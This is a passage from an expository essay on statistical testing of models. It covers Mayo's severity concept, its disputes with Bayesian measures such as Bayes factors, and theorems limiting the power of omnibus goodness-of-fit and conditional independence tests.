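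Neyman did sometimes use power to interpret results. In papers from the 1950s that Mayo and Spanos cite, he warned that failing to reject a hypothesis confirms it only if the test had a high probability, say 0.95, of detecting an appreciable error. This advice is good but imprecise. When a model passes, the test's power against an error of a given size is the minimum severity of the claim that the error is smaller than that, and the actual severity may be much higher. In one of Mayo and Spanos's examples, the power is 0.17 and the severity is 0.98.

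Power is still what a tester needs when planning, because there is no result yet. To have a 90% chance of detecting an excess of one degree, with the cut-off again at two standard errors, the plant's staff would need

$$n = \left(\frac{(2 + 1.28) \times 10}{1}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}080$$

readings, where 1.28 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 90%. If they then found nothing, they could be fairly confident that the excess was less than a degree.

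When a test does signal an error, the higher its power to detect a discrepancy of a given size, the weaker the evidence that the actual discrepancy exceeds that size. With an average of 152, exactly at the cut-off, the power against 153 is 0.84 but the severity for "above 153" is only 0.16. Against 151 the power is 0.16 and the severity for "above 151" is 0.84. Mayo and Spanos compare the test to a fishing net. If the mesh is fine enough to catch one-inch guppies, a catch is poor evidence of a nine-inch fish. Mayo's *How not to turn power on its head* (2026) criticizes the common assumption that a test provides poor evidence of any discrepancy it had low power to detect.

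In *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, Glymour argues that severity differs from power recalculated at the observed result, though some people equate the two. The formulas coincide when the test finds no error, but when it finds one they measure opposite tails of the distribution and add up to 1. Glymour also proves that more data do not always lower the severity of a false claim. If the true mean is exactly 153, the claim "below 153" is false, but its severity is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size. Someone who accepts every claim with a severity above 0.95 will accept this false one 5% of the time, even with a million readings. Glymour proposes requiring a higher severity as the sample grows. The problem is less alarming than it sounds, because it arises when the truth lies right at the edge of the claim, and an ordinary test with a fixed false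 alarm rate has the same limitation. If the true mean is 150, the severity of "below 153" climbs towards 1 as the readings accumulate.

### "But not otherwise"

Mayo's 1996 book defines a severe test as one with an overwhelmingly good chance of revealing a specific error if it exists, "but not otherwise". Without the last three words, a test that always reported an error would be ideal, because it would have 100% power to detect any error. But its reports would be no evidence of an error, because it would give the same report if there were none.

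A less extreme version of the same fault is easier to overlook. Suppose the plant's alarm goes off whenever the average of 100 readings reaches 147. Water at an acceptable 150 degrees would set it off 99.9% of the time. If we know only that the alarm went off, the claim that the water is above 150 therefore has a severity of just 0.001. If the alarm stayed silent, that would be strong evidence that the water was cooler than 150. Mayo makes the same point about a medical test so sensitive that it usually reports a disease even in healthy people. A positive result is poor evidence of the disease, though a negative result is good evidence of health.

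A test can be uninformative because it demands too much of a model. If an epidemic model has to reproduce every weekly count exactly, the true model will fail along with all the false ones. King and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the real counts with a range of simulated epidemics.

### Four kinds of mistake

To test a model severely, a tester has to look for something in particular, and so needs some idea of what could go wrong. Mayo (2025) lists four main kinds of mistake and adds that they would divide into many narrower ones.

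People make the first mistake when they take noise for a genuine effect. Mayo's 2018 book illustrates this with an experiment by the statistician R. A. Fisher, which tested Muriel Bristol-Roach's claim that she could taste whether the milk had gone into the cup before the tea. If she had been right about 9 cups out of 16, Fisher should not have been impressed, because a person who is only guessing does at least that well 40% of the time. (Mayo reports that she in fact got them all right.) A model that correctly predicts whether a share price will rise or fall on 9 days out of 16 should not impress us either. Modellers can also mistake noise for evidence against a model, by treating a chance bump in the data as a defect in the model and inventing a mechanism to explain it.

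The second mistake is getting the size of an effect wrong. A modeller makes it by concluding that a model has no bias because it passed a test, or that the bias must be serious because it failed one. With 10,000 readings, the standard error in the water example shrinks to a tenth of a degree, and an average of 150.2 is enough to reject the null hypothesis. But the claim that the true mean is below 150.5 then has a severity of 0.999. The result is evidence of an error, and also excellent evidence that the error is smaller than half a degree. With enough data almost any model will fail in this way, so the useful result is the estimate of how large the error is.

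Third, the statistical assumptions behind the test may be false. Every figure for the water plant assumes that the readings are independent. Suppose the staff took their 100 readings in four quick bursts of 25, and the temperature hardly changed within a burst. They would have about four independent readings, and the severity for "below 153" would be about 0.66, although their calculation would still give 0.98. This is a serious danger in complex systems, where what happens in one place or week depends heavily on what happened in the last. Epidemiologists wrongly assumed independence when they fitted models to running totals of Ebola cases. Mayo calls a severity figure only an "indication" until someone has checked the assumptions. Choosing the comparison after seeing the data, or tuning the model to them, can also make the figure wrong.

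The fourth mistake is to draw a scientific conclusion that the statistical result doesn't support. At the plant, the readings are evidence about the mean temperature of the water. They don't establish that the repair fixed the cooling system, since the water might be cool because of the weather.

Mayo's main historical example is the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers tested Einstein's theory of gravity against Newton's by measuring how far the sun bends starlight. The statistical question was whether the deflection exceeded 0.87 seconds of arc, the value derived from Newton's theory. A larger deflection would not by itself have shown that the sun's gravity was responsible. Defenders of Newton proposed other causes, and many of their explanations fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did, so researchers had to refute each one separately. According to Mayo, nobody had a stringent estimate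 of the deflection until the 1960s, when astronomers could use radio waves from quasars.

Shalizi accepts most of Mayo's account and agrees that severe tests can establish how an experiment will turn out, but is less convinced that scientists can often draw justified conclusions from this about the underlying objects and processes. Shalizi is also less confident than Mayo that scientists can always find a test that separates two hypotheses. Both doubts matter for complex systems, where the interesting claims are usually about mechanisms and several mechanisms can often produce the same data.

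## Does severity measure evidence, or do Bayesians have a better account?

Bayesians judge evidence by its effect on the probability of a hypothesis, so many of them think severity measures the wrong thing. A claim with a severity of 0.95 can have a probability of being true that is very far from 95%. Critics also object that severity depends on results that never occurred, that it gives no credit for bold predictions, and that no large theory could ever achieve high severity.

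### A positive test for a rare disease

Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Someone picked at random tests positive. The claim "this person is ill" agrees with the result, and if it were false, the test would have come out negative 95% of the time. The claim therefore seems to pass with a severity of 0.95. But out of 100,000 people, the test would pick out 99 of the 100 who are ill and 4,995 of the 99,900 who are healthy. The probability that a person with a positive result is ill is only

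$$\frac{99}{99 + 4{,}995} \approx 0.019$$

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they conclude from a positive result that the person is probably ill, overlooking how rare the disease is. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025) traces a long dispute over whether Mayo's account involves the same fallacy. The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 1997 that it does. He called the account "demonstrably unsound" because anyone who inferred illness from a positive result would nearly always be wrong.

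In reply, Mayo (1997), in *Error Statistics and Learning From Error*, points out that statisticians developed these tests for questions where no such base rate exists. When someone is drawn at random from a population with a known rate of disease, a follower of Mayo can calculate the probability that the person is ill exactly as a Bayesian would. Dethier finds the same distinction in Fisher, Neyman, Pearson and modern textbooks, and concludes that Howson misunderstood the theory. Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, goes further and denies that such examples are proper statistical tests.

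Howson had anticipated the reply, and said that mathematically one can treat any hypothesis as a random variable and give it a probability. Dethier grants this but answers that the issue is whether anyone has good grounds for a particular probability. Nobody can count how often SEIR models turn out to be true of epidemics in the way that doctors can count patients to find the rate of a disease.

So Mayo's account does not commit the fallacy, but we still need to know what the 0.95 means. Mayo says that severity measures how well someone has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Either can be high while the other is low. A lottery ticket has almost certainly lost, even if nobody has tested that claim by checking the draw. The claim that the patient is ill has passed a fairly demanding test but is still improbable.

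Mayo also tries to turn the example against Howson, using a breast cancer screening case in which one in 2,000 women has cancer. An abnormal result is practically certain for a woman with cancer and has a 1% chance for a woman with no breast disease. If we ignore other conditions, a woman with an abnormal result still has about a 95% probability of being healthy. Mayo complains that a Bayesian laboratory would therefore report good evidence of health whatever the result. Mayo reads the abnormal result as evidence against "no disease", but not as good evidence of cancer if benign conditions often produce the same result.

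This complaint is unfair to most Bayesians, who distinguish how probable a hypothesis is from how much the data have raised its probability. The positive result in the first example raises the probability of illness from 0.1% to 1.9%. That is strong evidence of illness, and a good reason for a second test, even though the person is probably healthy. Both sides can agree on this, but they still disagree about whether a report on a test should give its severity or the probability of the hypothesis. According to Dethier, the philosopher Peter Achinstein objects that passing a severe test is not by itself enough reason to believe anything. Dethier thinks critics like Achinstein merely assume that probabilities are what we care about, but also that Mayo's arguments are unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already favour classical statistics.

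Base rates do matter when modellers screen many candidates. Suppose neuroscientists test 1,000 possible connections in a circuit, only one of which exists, and their test has the error rates of the disease test. They will probably find the real connection along with about 50 false ones, and every connection they find will have passed with a severity of 0.95. They should use the base rate if they can estimate it. A single epidemic model has no comparable base rate, so its posterior probability would mostly reflect the modeller's choice of prior.

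### Which results count as evidence

Severity also conflicts with the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence the data provide about a set of hypotheses lies in the likelihoods, the probabilities of the observed data under each hypothesis. Under this principle, results that could have occurred but did not are irrelevant.

Severity can depend on when the experimenter planned to stop collecting data. Suppose that in a tea-tasting experiment like Fisher's, a taster gets 9 cups right and 3 wrong. If the plan was to serve 12 cups, someone who was only guessing would do at least this well 7.3% of the time. If the plan was to keep serving until the third mistake, the figure is 3.3%. The severity of "the taster is not just guessing" is therefore 0.927 under the first plan and 0.967 under the second, for the same cups and answers. If $\theta$ is the taster's chance of getting a cup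 right, the likelihood is proportional to $\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under both plans, so someone who accepts the likelihood principle sees no difference in the evidence. Mayo thinks the plan matters because it affects how easily luck could have produced an impressive score.

Bayesians who follow the principle often measure evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data $x$:

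$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(x \mid H_1)}{P(x \mid H_0)}$$

For the positive disease test, the Bayes factor in favour of illness is 0.99/0.05, or about 20. Multiplying the odds of illness before the test (1 to 999) by 20 gives odds of about 1 to 50 afterwards. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence, one between 10 and 30 is strong, and one above 100 is extreme. If a hypothesis allows a range of values, $P(x \mid H)$ is an average over that range, weighted by the prior probability of each value.

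### Credit for risky predictions

Popper valued theories that make risky predictions, and the psychologist Paul Meehl illustrated why with two weather forecasts. One theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. The second forecast is far more impressive if it comes true, because it allows only one pattern of wet and dry days in a 30-day month, while the first allows 4,060. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) argues that a Bayes factor directly rewards this kind of precision and severity does not.

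They imagine a trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder: psychotherapy alone, and psychotherapy with the drug MDMA. A vague hypothesis says that therapy alone succeeds in less than half of patients and therapy with the drug in more than half. A specific hypothesis puts the success rates at 20–30% and 70–80%. Van Dongen and colleagues compare each of these with a model in which every pair of success rates is equally probable. In that case the Bayes factor takes a simple form:

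$$BF = \frac{\text{share of the probability inside the hypothesis's range after the data}}{\text{share inside that range before the data}}$$

The table gives the results if a quarter of patients recover with therapy alone and three quarters recover with the drug.

| Hypothesis | Share before the data | Bayes factor, 4 patients per treatment | Bayes factor, 20 patients per treatment | Highest possible Bayes factor |
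|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 25% | 2.64 | 3.89 | 4 |
| Specific | 1% | 4.37 | 16.53 | 100 |

The specific hypothesis gets more support from 8 patients than the vague one gets from 40. No amount of data could raise the vague hypothesis's Bayes factor above 4, because it covered a quarter of the possibilities before the trial. More outcomes would also count against the specific hypothesis, since its Bayes factor drops towards zero if the success rates fall outside its narrow ranges.

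A Bayes factor has the advantage of combining fit and precision in one number. Very weak claims pass with high severity, so anyone using severity has to judge separately whether a claim is informative enough to be worth testing. But the numbers in the table depend on the assumption that all pairs of success rates were equally probable beforehand, and a severity calculation needs no such assumption.

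Van Dongen and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that severity leaves out what is normal. In Mayo's water example, when 100 readings average 152 degrees, the claim that the temperature is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. The severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100 degrees instead of 150. They find this absurd, because water 52 degrees hotter than normal obviously calls for action.

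The readings do call for action, but that is no reason to think that the water is above 153. Mayo replies that anyone who drew this conclusion from such readings would be following a procedure that is wrong 84% of the time when the true mean is 153. The Bayes factor for 153 against 100 is about $10^{587}$, but only because 100 explains the readings so badly. A mean of 152 explains them better than 153 does. The severity of "above 150" is 0.98, which is all the plant's managers need to know if 150 is already far too hot.

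### Two bad hypotheses

Mayo regards this as a general weakness of Bayes factors. They compare two hypotheses, and the better one may still be very bad. Suppose one hypothesis is that 90% of swans are white and the other is that all swans are black. Observing a single white swan makes the Bayes factor for the first hypothesis infinite, because white swans are impossible under the second. It would be infinite even if only 30 of 100 swans were white, although "30% are white" would then fit the data more than $10^{44}$ times better than "90% are white". For the 90% figure to pass severely, the data would have to rule out the other possible percentages, not only zero.

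Van Dongen and colleagues use the swans to make nearly the opposite point. They say that one white swan is plenty if the only rival claim is that all swans are black, but that telling 90% white from fewer than 80% takes a large sample, so how demanding a test is depends on the rival. They recommend comparing a claim with its most plausible and best-tested competitor. This is good advice, but it helps only if somebody has thought of a good competitor. It is easy to list every possible percentage of white swans, whereas someone modelling an epidemic or a circuit may have only two candidate models, both wrong.

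The other part of Mayo's reply concerns how researchers arrive at their data and hypotheses. Suppose a drug shows no benefit in a trial, and the researchers divide the patients by age, sex, job and so on until they find a subgroup that did better with the drug. The Bayes factor for a benefit in that subgroup may be high, and it would be just as high if they had named the subgroup in advance. But if they looked at 20 independent subgroups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they had a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit from a useless drug. Severity takes account of the search because it depends on everything the procedure could have found.

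A Bayesian can answer that a hypothesis found in this way deserves a low prior probability. Mayo thinks this misplaces the problem, because the search would have been a poor test of the benefit even if the benefit had been quite believable beforehand. A better Bayesian answer is to analyse all the subgroups in one model, so that the many disappointing results count against the few exciting ones. This works only if the analyst knows about the search and includes it in the analysis, and the Bayes factor for the chosen subgroup does not show that a search took place.

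Mayo makes a similar charge about optional stopping, in which researchers keep collecting data until they like the result. Someone who tests whether a mean is zero and stops as soon as the average is two standard errors from zero is certain to stop eventually, even if the mean is exactly zero. If they then compare zero with the value that best fits the data, the Bayes factor is $e^{2^2/2}$, or about 7.4, which counts as moderate evidence for an effect that does not exist.

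This charge is weaker than it looks, because it depends on choosing the alternative after seeing the data. If the researchers fix $H_1$ beforehand, the average Bayes factor when $H_0$ is true is

$$\sum_x P(x \mid H_0)\,\frac{P(x \mid H_1)}{P(x \mid H_0)} = \sum_x P(x \mid H_1) = 1$$

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most one time in twenty. Jean Ville proved that this limit holds even for someone who checks after every observation and stops at the best moment. It also holds when $H_1$ covers a range of values, as long as $H_0$ is a single value and the researchers chose the prior over the range in advance, although Mayo says it holds only when each hypothesis is a single value. Bayes factors therefore control some errors, but not the error of picking a hypothesis because it fits the data.

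Van Dongen and colleagues want Bayesians to control errors too, by designing experiments that are unlikely to give misleading evidence. In one of their examples, with 36 people in each of two groups, a Bayes factor would wrongly favour "no effect" 9.6% of the time when a moderate effect exists. With 190 people per group, this falls to 0.2%. They propose that a claim has evidence in its favour only if its Bayes factor is high and the experiment was unlikely to mislead. Mayo correctly objects that this contradicts the likelihood principle, which they also accept and which makes the design irrelevant once the data are in. The easiest way to resolve the contradiction is to give up the principle and keep the proposal, which would bring them close to Mayo's position.

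### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Severity also has difficulty with rivals that no one has thought of yet. Newton's theory of gravity passed many tests before anyone had thought of general relativity, which predicts the same results for those tests to within the accuracy of the instruments of the time. If general relativity is true, Newton's theory was bound to pass, so by Mayo's definition none of those tests was severe for Newton's theory as a whole. Roberts's *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* shows how to construct such a rival to any far-reaching theory, by supposing that some unknown field is too weak to matter in the region of space and time where scientists have tested the theory but has large effects elsewhere. The new theory agrees with the old one on every test so far, so none of those tests can have been severe for either.

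Mayo largely accepts this and answers that "only limited aspects of theories are severely warranted" at any stage. The 1919 eclipse could severely test a claim about how far starlight bends near the sun, but not all of general relativity. A severe test also doesn't have to rule out everything else that might be true. In the 1997 reply to Howson, Mayo compares a severe test to a test for strep throat. A doctor can learn from it whether a patient has strep without a list of all the other causes of a sore throat.

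Roberts doubts that testing smaller claims solves the problem. To conclude from the eclipse photographs that light bends near the sun, astronomers had to assume that nothing else along its path, such as an odd dust cloud, had bent it. Nobody could test for every such cause. Strictly speaking, the photographs severely test only a claim about how far the images of certain stars had shifted between two sets of plates. Roberts proposes to call a test severe relative to stated background assumptions. Someone could abuse this by picking convenient assumptions, so he would be impressed only by assumptions that let scientists measure the same quantity in several independent ways. A false assumption would then probably make the measurements disagree.

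Dale (2023), in *Confirming the Null*, agrees that a strict reading makes severe testing impossible and suggests testing instead whether the theory's predictions for a given kind of experiment are accurate to within a stated margin $M$. Let $\theta$ be the theory's typical error in that kind of experiment. The tester calculates a confidence interval for $\theta$, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of uses. The theory is adequate if the whole interval lies between $-M$ and $M$, and inadequate if it lies entirely outside that range. If the interval is partly inside and partly outside, the test is inconclusive.

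Suppose a hospital can cope with an epidemic forecast that is off by up to 50 cases a week on average. An interval of 10 to 35 cases for the average error would show that the model is good enough, 60 to 90 would show that it is not, and 30 to 70 would mean that the hospital needs more data. An unconceived rival that makes the same forecasts would not undermine a finding that the model is adequate, because the rival would be adequate too. Dale also proves that, with ordinary confidence intervals, no data could confirm that the error is exactly zero, since an interval always has some width. The approach is limited because its result applies only to experiments of that kind, and somebody has to justify the margin.

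Bayesians can set exotic rivals aside by giving them a low prior probability, as Roberts notes. This is reasonable for a hidden field that affects gravity only in distant galaxies, but much less so for a complex system, where the rivals are numerous and ordinary. Prinz and colleagues found more than 450,000 lobster circuits that matched all 15 features of the real rhythm, and giving all but one of them a low prior would have been guesswork. A Bayesian who wants the probability of a theory also needs to know how probable the data would be if the theory were false in some way that nobody has imagined. Mayo remarks that this would require predicting the future course of science. Dale's approach avoids the problem by claiming less, which is the better choice for models of complex systems.

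### What happens as data accumulate

Glymour showed that more data do not always make severity a better guide. If the water's true mean temperature is exactly 153 degrees, the false claim that it is below 153 passes a fixed severity threshold just as often with a huge sample as with a small one.

Raising the threshold as the sample grows fixes this with little drawback. If the tester demanded a severity of 0.999 with 10,000 readings, the false claim would pass only once in a thousand tries. The claim "below 153" would still pass practically every time if the true mean were 152. Glymour adds that no single schedule of rising thresholds works equally well for every alternative, because closer values need more readings to tell apart. For example, if the true mean were 152.9, the true claim "below 153" would pass only about 2% of the time with 10,000 readings and a threshold of 0.999.

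Bayes factors do better in one respect. If the true mean is exactly 150, the Bayes factor for "exactly 150" against a spread-out alternative tends to grow without limit as readings accumulate, and nobody has to adjust a threshold. But it depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose 10,000 readings average 150.2, two standard errors above 150. The Bayes factor favours exactly 150 by about 13.5 to 1 if the alternative is a bell curve of possible means centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, but it favours the alternative by 7.4 to 1 if the alternative is a mean of 150.2. Mayo objects that the spread-out alternative makes it too easy to miss small but real discrepancies.

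For an engineer, an estimate of how far the mean is from 150 is more useful than either ratio. The severity figures for these readings indicate a difference of less than half a degree. A Bayesian who initially treats all means as equally probable gets posterior probabilities equal to the severity figures. In simple problems like this one, the choice between the two schools makes little practical difference.

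### Fitting with Bayes, checking for errors

Shalizi and the statistician Andrew Gelman set out a middle position in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013). They use Bayesian methods to estimate a model's parameters, but not to decide whether the model is any good. They treat the prior as one more assumption of the model, which data can count against, and not as a record of what somebody believes.

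Their main reason is that Bayesian updating can only move probability among the models someone has listed. If every listed model is false, the probability will usually concentrate on the least wrong one, which may still be very wrong. A Bayesian who considers only "90% of swans are white" and "all swans are black" will be certain of the 90% figure after seeing one white swan, and will stay certain even when only 30 out of 100 turn out to be white.

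Gelman and Shalizi therefore add a check that looks for errors. The modeller draws parameter values from the posterior distribution, simulates a new set of data $y^{\text{rep}}$ from each draw, and calculates how often the simulated data are at least as extreme as the real data $y$ on some test statistic $T$:

$$p = P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big)$$

If the 90% model generated samples of 100 swans, practically none would contain as few as 30 white ones. The modeller would see that something was wrong without needing a better hypothesis. An epidemiologist could check a Bayesian epidemic model in the same way, using the week-to-week correlation that King and colleagues calculated for Ebola.

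Mayo (2013) welcomed the idea that such checks can put Popper's demand for severe tests into practice, and suggested that error statistics might supply a foundation for Bayesian methods. According to Mayo, some regulators already combine the two schools by using simulations to find the false alarm rate of Bayesian clinical trials.

The combination suits complex systems well because Bayesian fitting can handle many uncertain parameters at once, and the checks can reveal faults that all the candidate models share. However, checking a model this way means giving up the likelihood principle, because the result depends on simulated data that nobody observed. How severe the check is also depends on the test statistic. For example, a modeller who simulates swans and looks only at whether any are white will find nothing wrong with the 90% model.

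## Can one test catch every kind of error?

No, a test can be good at detecting only a limited number of the moderate-sized errors a model might contain. A theorem establishes this limit, which supports Shalizi's description of a comparison as a test for one particular kind of error.

An omnibus test is meant to detect any kind of departure from a model, so the tester needn't guess in advance what is wrong. The best-known example is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of the data with the one the model predicts. For every possible value, the tester finds the gap between the share of observations below it and the share the model predicts. The test statistic is the largest gap. The Cramér–von Mises test uses an average of the squared gaps instead.

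Both tests are consistent, so they will detect any given departure if the sample is large enough. But *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity* (Inglot and Ledwina, 1996) cites simulations with moderate samples in which the same tests detected only a few kinds of departure with any regularity.

### Directions and a limited budget

Errors in a model differ in shape as well as size. If a model predicts the distribution of waiting times at Old Faithful, we can replace each real waiting time with the fraction of the model's waiting times that are shorter. If the model is right, these fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1. If real waits tend to be shorter than predicted, too many fractions fall near 0 and too few near 1. If the waits vary more than predicted, too many fall near both ends. We can build any uneven pattern by adding simple waves, much as we can build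 a sound from pure tones.

Statisticians call each such shape a direction. Two directions are orthogonal if an error in one does not affect the best statistic for detecting an error in the other. There are infinitely many orthogonal directions because there is always a finer wave.

Let $K$ be the size of an error, measured by how many standard errors it shifts the statistic that best detects it. At the water plant, the average of 100 readings had a standard error of one degree, so an excess of two degrees has $K = 2$.

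Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proves that any goodness-of-fit test has appreciable power in only finitely many orthogonal directions. Let $a$ be the false alarm rate, and let $\beta_i$ be the test's highest power against errors of size up to $K$ in direction $i$. Then

$$\sum_i (\beta_i - a)^2 \le a(1-a)\left(e^{K^2} - 1\right)$$

The left side adds up the squared gains in power over the false alarm rate, which is the power a test would have if it ignored the data and raised the alarm at random. The right side is an upper limit that is the same for every test.

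With $a = 0.05$ and $K = 2$, a one-sided test aimed at a single error of this size detects it about 64% of the time. For any test, the squared differences between power and $a$, summed over orthogonal directions, total at most $0.05 \times 0.95 \times (e^4 - 1) \approx 2.55$. Each direction with 50% power contributes $(0.50 - 0.05)^2 \approx 0.20$, so no test can reach 50% power in more than 12 orthogonal directions.

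The proof uses the fact that one quantity cannot be strongly correlated with many independent ones, because the squared correlations add up to at most 1. Here that quantity is the alarm, which equals 1 if it sounds and 0 if it does not. When the model is correct, the alarm has a variance of $a(1-a)$. Each possible error has a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are with the error than without it. For an error of size $K$, this ratio has a variance of $e^{K^2} - 1$, and the ratios for orthogonal errors are independent. A test's gain in power against an error equals the covariance between the alarm and that error's likelihood ratio. The budget follows because the alarm can be strongly correlated with only a few of the ratios, or weakly correlated with many.

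Real tests usually fall well short of the limit. Neyman's "smooth test", proposed in 1937, computes a statistic for each of a chosen number of directions and adds up the squares with equal weight. The table compares its approximate power with Janssen's limit for a test that spreads its power evenly, again with $a = 0.05$ and $K = 2$.

| Orthogonal directions covered | Janssen's limit on power in each | Power of Neyman's smooth test in each |
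|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 21% |
| 100 | 21% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 6% |

A model with an error of this size in just one of 100 directions would probably still pass a smooth test that uses all 100. Passing is therefore poor evidence against an error in any particular direction, even though the test checks every one of them.

### What more data can do

The effect of more data depends on the kind of error. For an error of fixed size, such as a two-degree excess, $K$ grows with the square root of the number of readings. Increasing the readings from 100 to 225 raises $K$ from 2 to 3, and raises the limit on the number of directions in which a test could reach 50% power from 12 to about 1,900. With enough data, the limit stops mattering for any particular error, which is why omnibus tests can be consistent despite the theorem. But a test may still fall well short of the limit. Neyman's smooth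 test with 1,900 directions would have only about 7% power in each.

Statisticians also study errors that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, because these stay near the limit of what can be detected with a sample of that size. For such errors $K$ does not change with $n$, and Janssen shows that the bound doesn't either. A larger sample lets the tester look for smaller errors, but among these the test again works well in only a few directions.

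So testing broadly requires more data. The smooth test with 100 directions needs about eight times as many observations to detect an error as often as the aimed test does (64% of the time). A physicist who can run the experiment overnight may be glad to collect them, but an epidemiologist with 20 weekly counts from an outbreak can't get that much more data.

### What the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for

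A test can be more sensitive to some errors than to others even when nobody designed it that way. Janssen reports that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is, roughly speaking, most sensitive to errors in the median. Bickel, Ritov and Stoker (2006), in *Tailor-Made Tests for Goodness of Fit to Semiparametric Hypotheses*, make the same observation and add that this sensitivity was not intended. It results from describing the data by the share of observations below each value.

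Suppose there are 400 observations, converted to fractions between 0 and 1 as before. One faulty model has 14% too many fractions near 0, tapering smoothly to 14% too few near 1. In another, surpluses and shortages of up to 14% alternate in five narrow waves. Both errors have $K = 2$, so a test designed for either one would detect it about 64% of the time. The smooth slope makes the share of observations below the middle wrong by 4.5 percentage points. In the wavy model, each surplus is soon cancelled by the shortage beside it, so the share below any value is never wrong by more than 0.45 points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a model only when it finds a gap of about 6.8 points between the observed and predicted shares. Random variation will often bring the slope's gap up to that size, but the test will reject the wavy model hardly more often than it would reject a correct one.

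Old Faithful's waiting times form two clusters, which makes them a difficult case for this test. A model with a single cluster between those two could have the right median but badly misrepresent the shape. The test might well detect an error that large with the hundreds of eruptions on record, but a tester who suspected two clusters could find them with far fewer eruptions.

The same limitation affects tests of regression models, which predict the average of one variable from others. *On the Lack of Power of Omnibus Specification Tests* (Escanciano, 2009) shows that omnibus tests of these models have substantial power against small errors only in a finite set of directions, which the researcher usually doesn't know.

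### Letting the data choose

An adaptive test seems to avoid this limitation because it uses the data to select which directions to test. Inglot and Ledwina study a version of Neyman's smooth test that starts with one direction and adds others from a prepared list only if they improve the fit enough. They prove that for errors that shrink somewhat more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, this test is asymptotically as efficient as the best possible test in each of many directions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests achieve this efficiency in only one direction. Inglot and Ledwina conclude that their test, unlike the classical ones, is truly an omnibus test.

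Janssen replies that the budget applies to adaptive tests too. Inglot and Ledwina's test adds a second direction only if doing so raises the log-likelihood by more than $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$. If an error in the second direction stays at size $K = 2$ as the sample grows, it passes this threshold about 33% of the time with 400 observations, 15% with 10,000 and 4% with a million. In the limit, the test uses only the first direction on its list, and its power in any direction orthogonal to that one is no higher than its false alarm rate. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is then better for errors of this size, since it has at least a little power in every direction.

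The two results are compatible because they concern errors of different sizes, and because Inglot and Ledwina also let the false alarm rate fall towards zero as the sample grows. Janssen still considers adaptive tests worthwhile, but would set the hurdle so that the test still has some chance of going beyond the first direction. This seems right. An adaptive test is a good choice when the errors are fairly large and their shape is unknown. But somebody still has to write the list and decide what comes first, and the usual lists begin with the broadest, smoothest waves.

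### Errors of dependence

All the tests so far assume that the observations are independent, which is seldom safe in a complex system. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't check this assumption, because its result doesn't depend on the order of the observations. Freedman (2009), in *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives*, proves that no test can check independence against dependence in general, because none can guarantee more power than its false alarm rate against every form of dependence. Freedman concludes that data alone cannot establish the basic assumptions of regression models.

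Hennig (2021), in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable*, gives a simple example in which every pair of observations has the same correlation. This happens when one random error affects all of them equally:

$$X_i = \mu + Z + E_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the true mean, $E_i$ is a separate random error for each observation, and $Z$ is drawn once and shared by all observations. At the water plant, $Z$ might be the error caused by a fault in the only thermometer. The readings look exactly like independent readings scattered around $\mu + Z$, so no analysis of them can detect the correlation, however many there are.

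If the correlation is only 0.05 and single readings still have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the average of 100 readings has a standard error of about 2.4 degrees instead of 1. The staff sound the alarm when the average reaches 152, so with the water at exactly 150 they would sound it about 21% of the time, not 2% as they believe. More readings from the same thermometer wouldn't help, but checking it in water of known temperature would, as Mayo checked the bathroom scales with objects of known weight.

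Many forms of dependence are much easier to detect. If each reading resembles the one before it, comparing successive readings will show this, and so would comparing thermometers if there were more than one. In both cases, the tester has to know what to compare.

### Direct links between parts

Modellers of complex systems often want to know whether two parts affect each other directly. Suppose cases of a disease in two villages rise and fall together. If they do so only because both respond to rainfall, the two case counts are conditionally independent given rainfall. Once we know the rainfall, knowing one village's count doesn't help us predict the other's.

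Without rainfall, a tester with many independent pairs of observations could shuffle one village's counts to see how strong an association chance alone produces. This keeps the false alarm rate under control whatever the distributions are, and the test can have useful power. But *Discussion of 'Multivariate Fisher's independence test for multivariate dependence'* (2022) points out that with continuous data, no such test has power against all forms of dependence at once, even if their strength is fixed. Most tests in use do best with broad, smooth patterns, and the paper calls this a methodological choice.

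Testing for conditional independence is harder. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that if a test keeps its false alarm rate at or below $a$ for every conditionally independent continuous distribution, its power is at most $a$ against every alternative. Such a test doesn't work even in the few directions that Janssen's theorem allows.

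If rainfall were recorded only as "wet" or "dry", the tester could compare the villages separately in wet weeks and in dry weeks. But when rainfall is continuous, no two weeks have exactly the same amount. For any data in which the villages do affect each other, one can construct an imaginary world in which they don't, and the far decimal places of the rainfall figure encode whatever the two counts have in common. Data from that world would look practically the same as the real data. A test that keeps false positives rare must rarely report an effect in the imaginary world, so it will rarely report one in the real case either.

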